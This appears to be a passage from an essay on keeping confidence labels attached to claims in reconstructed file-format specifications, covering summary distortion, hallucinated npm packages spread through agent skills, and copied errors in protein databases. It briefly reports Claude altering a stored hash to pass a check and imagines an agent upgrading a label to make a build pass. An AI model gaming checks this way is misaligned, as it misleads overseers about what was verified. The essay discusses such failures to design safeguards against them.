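Someone who writes a program to create new weather-station files will look up the header and start filling in bytes. A list of unknowns at the end of the document is easy to miss at that point, and an agent that rarely goes back may never connect it with the header. The gap should be in the row for the field, along with what to do about it:

| Bytes | Contents | To write a new file |
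|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | File size minus 16 in all 400 files (observed); probably the length of all the data (inferred) | Calculate it, and write only one recording per file |
| 8–9 | 2 in all 400 files (observed); perhaps a format version (recalled) | Copy from a file made by the same station |
| 14–15 | Zero in all 400 files (observed); purpose unknown | Copy from a file made by the same station |

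The last column lets the developer continue without guessing what the bytes mean. Copying them preserves what the original station wrote, but the value could be wrong in a new recording if it describes something that has changed.

The code can also show what is still unknown. If the function that writes a header has no default value for bytes 14–15, the program won't run until someone supplies one. A default of zero would be more convenient, but it would hide from later users that the correct value is unknown.

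The line that explains missing labels should also appear wherever people or agents start reading. An agent may receive only one section of a long specification, so it may never see a rule on the first page.

### If readers stop noticing the labels

People may ignore a page on which every line has a label, and the experiments give this objection some support. People looked at the sources, even briefly, for fewer than one in ten cited answers. In the first headline experiment, a small "disputed" notice, used instead of a red stamp, lowered accuracy ratings by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pennycook and colleagues think many people may not have noticed or understood it. Labels also make a specification longer, and longer instructions can cost more each time an agent reads them.

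One answer is to keep a label in every record but show readers fewer of them. A script can check that no label is missing, then print the specification and mark only the claims that aren't labeled "observed". The weather-station header would have six marks instead of eleven. Only 27 of the 517 claims about the cash machine would be marked, but readers would be relying on the agents to have correctly labeled the other 490 "observed".

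Another answer is to make some labels work even when nobody reads them. Each critical part of a program can list the claims it depends on, and the tool that builds the program can refuse to continue if any of them is too weak:

```json
{
  "function": "write_header",
  "critical": true,
  "uses": ["H4", "H6"],
  "accept": ["observed", "tested"]
}
```

The build stops and lists both claims because H4 (the length) is inferred and H6 (the version) is recalled. The developer can test the claims or rewrite the function to avoid them, for instance by copying bytes 8–9 from an existing file. If neither is possible, a named person can approve an exception and give a reason. A documented claim also doesn't pass in this example, because manuals are often wrong about what a program does.

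The check should cover only places where a mistake would be serious or hard to notice, such as payment rules, code that overwrites original files, and anything that will run after the old system is gone. If it blocked every screen and report, developers would approve exceptions without reading them.

It also gives whoever does the work a reason to upgrade a label. An agent told to make the build pass could mark H6 as tested, much as Claude changed the stored hash when it couldn't match a function in Snowboard Kids 2. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the labels, the list of critical functions or the exceptions, and a person should approve any change to what counts as critical.

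## How an unchecked specification becomes the accepted one

A build check protects only the project that runs it. When other people copy a specification, they may take the text without the records behind it, and a guess can spread until it looks well established. With the weather-station header, it might happen like this:

1. The specification says that bytes 8–9 hold the number 2 in all 400 files (observed) and that this may be a format version (recalled).
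2. An agent shortens the specification for the project's front page and writes "Bytes 8–9: format version (2)".
3. Two other projects copy that line into their own documentation.
4. Someone asks a second agent to find support for the claim. It finds the two projects and labels the claim as documented, with two sources.
5. A hobbyist builds replacement electronics for broken stations. The new software follows the specification and writes a 2 in bytes 8–9 of every file, however many sensors the station has.
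6. Some of the new files reach the archive, and a third agent counts them as further evidence for the version number.

All the support that the claim gains in steps 4 and 6 comes from the first agent's guess.

### How a summary drops the label

The agent in step 2 dropped both the label and the words "in all 400 files". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured a similar loss. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts, looking for summaries that dropped a quantity such as "75%", put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

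Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models did better, and their summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals. All of these models are now old.

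Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested how models paraphrase single sentences, where there is little reason to leave anything out. Five models rewrote scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Most of the five were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what a scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. People who judged such pairs often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

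The changes can build up when a model rewrites its own output. When a Claude 4.5 model paraphrased the radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% did after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion also accumulates in chains of translations.

Changing the model's settings isn't a dependable remedy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* recommends controlling the temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the likeliest word. But Belem and colleagues found that choosing words this way made models inflate certainty more. Their prompts for preserving certainty reduced the problem without removing it.

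If each rewrite starts from the previous version and keeps 90% of the remaining labels, the share left after *n* rewrites is 0.9^*n*. That is 59% after five rewrites, 53% after six and 48% after seven. The five-rewrite figure is close to the radiology result, but the comparison is loose because Belem and colleagues studied hedges such as "may" rather than labels such as "(recalled)", which a script can count.

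If every version starts from the original records instead, the seventh version has 90% of the labels, as the first does. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence for working this way. Agents played small text games whose rules they had to discover. In one setup, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain did only about as well as a single agent that had played four rounds and kept its full history.

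When the writer of each note could also read the record of every earlier round, the chain recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest, even though the notes were the same length or shorter. Asking the writers to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out or still open made little difference. Labelling how well supported each claim is doesn't restore evidence that the writer never saw.

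### One invented name in 237 repositories

JavaScript programmers publish reusable code as packages in a public registry called npm, and the command `npx` downloads a package and runs it. No package called react-codeshift had ever been published when Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already referred to it.

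The name seems to blend the names of two real packages: jscodeshift, a general tool for making the same change across a lot of code, and react-codemod, which does this for programs built with React. Such blends are common. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* cites a test of 16 models in which 38% of the invented package names combined two real things.

Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a single commit from 17 October 2025. It contained 47 agent skills, which are files of instructions for AI agents. A language model had generated all of them, and apparently nobody had reviewed them. At least two told agents to run react-codeshift, with file paths that looked like those of a real package.

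Most of the 237 repositories were forks, which copy a whole project at once, so the number doesn't show that 237 people had read the instruction or tried it. About 100 kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, someone had translated it into Japanese, and another copy used `bunx`, a different command for running packages.

Some agents seem to have tried it. Eriksen says a newly registered package normally gets 60–100 downloads on its first day, from automatic mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one got about 74 on the first day and one to four on each of the next five. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although download counts don't show who downloaded the package. The package was empty and did no harm, but an attacker could have registered the name first and put anything in it.

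In an earlier case, models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. According to Durnas, the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name in early 2024, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its projects.

Anyone could have discovered that either name was unregistered by looking it up in the registry. After Eriksen registered react-codeshift, that name would have passed the check, even though the package still couldn't do what the skills said it did. No registry lists the purpose of bytes 8–9, so a claim about them can't be checked this way.

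### Copied functions in protein databases

Biologists have studied this kind of spread for decades. Public databases hold the sequences of millions of proteins, most of which nobody has tested in a laboratory. For the untested ones, software usually finds a similar protein and copies the description of its function, which may itself have been copied from another protein.

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) checked four databases against 37 families of enzymes whose functions were well established by experiment. In the three databases that relied mainly on automatic methods, the average share of sequences labelled with the wrong function ranged from about 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, where experts review the entries, it was close to zero for most families. In one of the automatic databases, almost none of the sequences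 that scientists submitted in 1993 were labelled with the wrong function, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

About 85% of the errors gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. Many enzymes belong to a broad group that shares some chemistry, and the databases listed one particular reaction from that group. According to *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, the general function was still right in most of these cases. The 37 families were harder than average to tell apart, so the rates don't apply to proteins in general. A later laboratory study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 sequences from a different class of enzymes and inferred that at least 78% of the class may be labeled with the wrong function.

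Databases dropped qualifiers here too. One reference source used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a stretch of sequence found in enzymes with many different functions. Other databases copied the name without the word "domain", so it appeared to describe one enzyme that carried out both reactions. Schnoes and colleagues say that no such enzyme exists in that group.

#### A model of copied errors

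Walter Gilks and colleagues developed a probability model of such chains in 2002. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the model to databases arranged in levels. A much simpler version shows how copying alone can make a database worse.

Let *q* be the share of entries that are correct, and *c* the chance that copying introduces a new error, for instance because two similar proteins do different things. If a new entry copies an existing one at random, it is correct with probability:

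*q* × (1 − *c*)

After *k* successive copies, an entry that began correct is still correct with probability (1 − *c*)^*k*, which is 60% after ten copies if *c* is 5%. The accuracy of a whole database declines more slowly, because many new entries copy early ones. If the database grows only by copying, its correct share *q* falls in proportion to *n*^(−*c*), where *n* is the number of entries. With the same *c*, each doubling multiplies *q* by about 0.966, so a database that started with no errors would be about 71% correct after ten doublings.

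Experiments limit the decline. If a share *t* of new entries comes from experiments and is always correct, *q* eventually settles where new entries are as accurate as old ones:

*q* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q* × (1 − *c*)

*q* = *t* / (*t* + *c* − *tc*)

With both *t* and *c* at 5%, the database ends up only 51% correct, although it must grow enormously to get near that level. In practice, *t* can be even smaller. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 count in which about 7,000 of 214,000 proteins with a unique enzyme number, roughly 3%, had experimental support for that number.

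This version assumes that software picks the entry to copy at random, that copying never repairs an error and that nobody corrects old entries. The first is unrealistic because real software looks for the closest match, and stricter matching would lower *c*. The third is more realistic. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96% still listed the same function.

The rise in errors between 1993 and 2005 fits such a model but doesn't prove that copying was the cause, because the records don't show where each function came from. However, Schnoes and colleagues found groups of similar proteins assigned the same wrong function. These groups often grew around one early mistake, a pattern that is hard to explain without copying.

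#### An error that became its own evidence

Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced a mistake about a yeast enzyme from a database into a scientific paper and back. The enzyme breaks down the compound ureidoglycolate and releases urea. A 1991 paper on its gene called it "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" but didn't state the reaction. The following year, the commission that names enzymes gave the same name to a plant enzyme that releases ammonia.

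In October 1993, the yeast enzyme's entry in Swiss-Prot listed a reaction that releases ammonia. The paper cited in the entry didn't describe this reaction, so a curator had probably added it by matching the names. Automatic copying then spread the reaction to the entries for thousands of related genes. Years later, researchers published the structure of the matching bacterial protein and repeated the reaction listed in the databases. The databases then cited their paper as evidence for the reaction.

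The error lasted about 20 years, even though several papers had described the reaction correctly and one had tested it directly. It began in Swiss-Prot, the most accurate of the four databases that Schnoes and colleagues examined. Expert review makes such errors rarer, but readers may be less likely to question those that remain.

Even when curators correct an entry, the copies can stay wrong. In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) tracked sentences through old versions of UniProtKB, which combines Swiss-Prot with a much larger, automatically annotated database. More than 8,000 sentences remained in other entries after disappearing from the ones where they first occurred. In a sample of these, about 30% appeared to be wrong and another 35% inconsistent.

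Pop and colleagues concede that old warnings about such errors may seem overstated, since biology has advanced a great deal with these databases. Errors may cancel out or get lost in the volume of data, and careful experiments catch some of them. A biologist who doubts an entry can usually still obtain the protein and test it, but someone who doubts the weather-station header may have neither a working station nor the original software.

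### When adoption makes a claim true

Sometimes a false claim becomes true because people act on it. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. In 2025, its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) explains that ChatGPT was telling people to import this tablature into Soundslice to hear it, although Soundslice had never supported the format.

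The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the feature instead. Holovaty was happy to add something useful but uneasy about developing features "in response to misinformation". ChatGPT's claim was false when the first users acted on it, and it became true because Soundslice's developers could change the product.

Nobody can do the same for a format whose makers stopped using it in 2011. If every new program treats bytes 8–9 as a version number, those bytes are a version number in the files those programs write, but in the old recordings they still mean whatever the station's makers intended. A specification can cover both, but it should describe them as two formats, each with its own claims and evidence.

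### When new files confirm the guess

Anyone can undo the mistakes in steps 2 to 4 by starting again from the 400 original recordings, as long as those are intact. The files written by the hobbyist's software are more harmful because they change the evidence itself.

Suppose 600 of them end up in the same archive as the 400 originals, with nothing to distinguish them. An agent finds a 2 in all 1,000 files and uses the 3/*n* shortcut to lower its upper bound on the share of files with a different value from 0.75% to 0.3%. But the new files don't show what the original stations wrote, so the bound should stay at 0.75%.

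The new files can also ruin a well-designed test. Suppose the agent looks for a recording from a station with three sensors, whose header should hold a 3 if the number counts sensors. It finds a file it has never seen before, with three sets of readings and a 2 in the header. The version-number interpretation now seems to meet every condition for the tested label, but the software that wrote the file put the 2 there because it was following the specification.

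If the 2 was really a count of sensors, the archive would have exposed the mistake before it was contaminated, but now it appears to support the mistaken reading. Someone could check a file in a documented format against the published standard, but this format has no specification other than the one being tested.

### Slowing the spread

Someone who finds the same claim in several places should trace each one to its origin and count all copies of one guess as one source. The 237 repositories would count as one source, and so would the two projects in step 4. Odd mistakes can reveal copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries that share the misspelling "Putaitve", which suggests that software copied the line. *No wisdom in the crowd* warns that a majority of automatic annotations can look like collective wisdom but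 proves nothing.

Two agents can also make the same guess without copying each other. Models repeatedly suggested huggingface-cli, so two agents that both call bytes 8–9 a version number may share a habit from training. An unsupported guess should therefore count as one source, however many models make it. This could sometimes undervalue real agreement, but only until someone finds evidence in an artifact.

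A label is more likely to survive copying if it is part of what people copy. If a field is called `maybe_version`, any program that uses the name also records the doubt, while a label in a separate column is easily left out. The label should also have a fixed meaning. Schnoes and colleagues ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely" when they counted errors, because the databases didn't define them and software couldn't sort by them. They recommended evidence codes instead.

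A script can also generate the front page from the records at each release, so that no agent has to summarise the previous summary. The project still cannot control what other people write about the format, and a developer can rename `maybe_version` in seconds.

Corrections need to reach the people who use a claim. Dependency tracking finds the affected claims within a project, but copies elsewhere usually don't link back to the original. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in biology, where an error may need correcting in several databases. In some archives, only the person who submitted a record can change it.

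A specification's maintainers can give each claim a permanent number and publish a list of withdrawn claims for other projects' build tools to check. This works only for projects that kept the numbers. Searching for the text is less reliable because it misses copies with small changes. Eriksen advises people to search their code for `npx react-codeshift`, but that would miss the copy that uses `bunx`.

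Software built from a reconstruction should mark the files it writes. It may be tempting to put the mark in bytes 14–15, but nobody knows what those bytes do, and an original program might reject the file. A separate record is safer:

```json
{
  "file": "station7-2026-11-20.wrec",
  "sha256": "hash of the finished file",
  "written_by": "replacement logger, version 1.2",
  "specification": "WREC header, revision 4",
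  "relied_on": ["H4", "H6"]
}
```

The last entry shows that the file isn't evidence for H4 or H6, because the software calculated the length according to H4 and wrote the 2 according to H6. The file's temperature readings may still be good.

Records kept separately from files can get lost when people email or rename the files, so the archive should also list the hashes of all known originals before anyone releases software that writes the format. A file that isn't on the list doesn't count as evidence about the original format until someone establishes where it came from. This may exclude some genuine recordings that turn up later, which is a loss when few survive. Pop and colleagues note that biological databases have no tool for recognising computer-generated data and depend on submitters to identify it.

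The surviving artifacts should be in a folder that agents can read but not change. Specifications, summaries, altered test copies and files from new software belong somewhere else. Otherwise, an agent may find an earlier agent's specification beside the original manual and cite both as evidence.

Separate folders don't stop an agent from finding a published specification through a web search. Companies may also train later models on the specification. A model that seems to remember an obscure format could then be repeating an earlier agent's guess about it. An altered-input test might show that the model answered from memory, but not where the memory came from.
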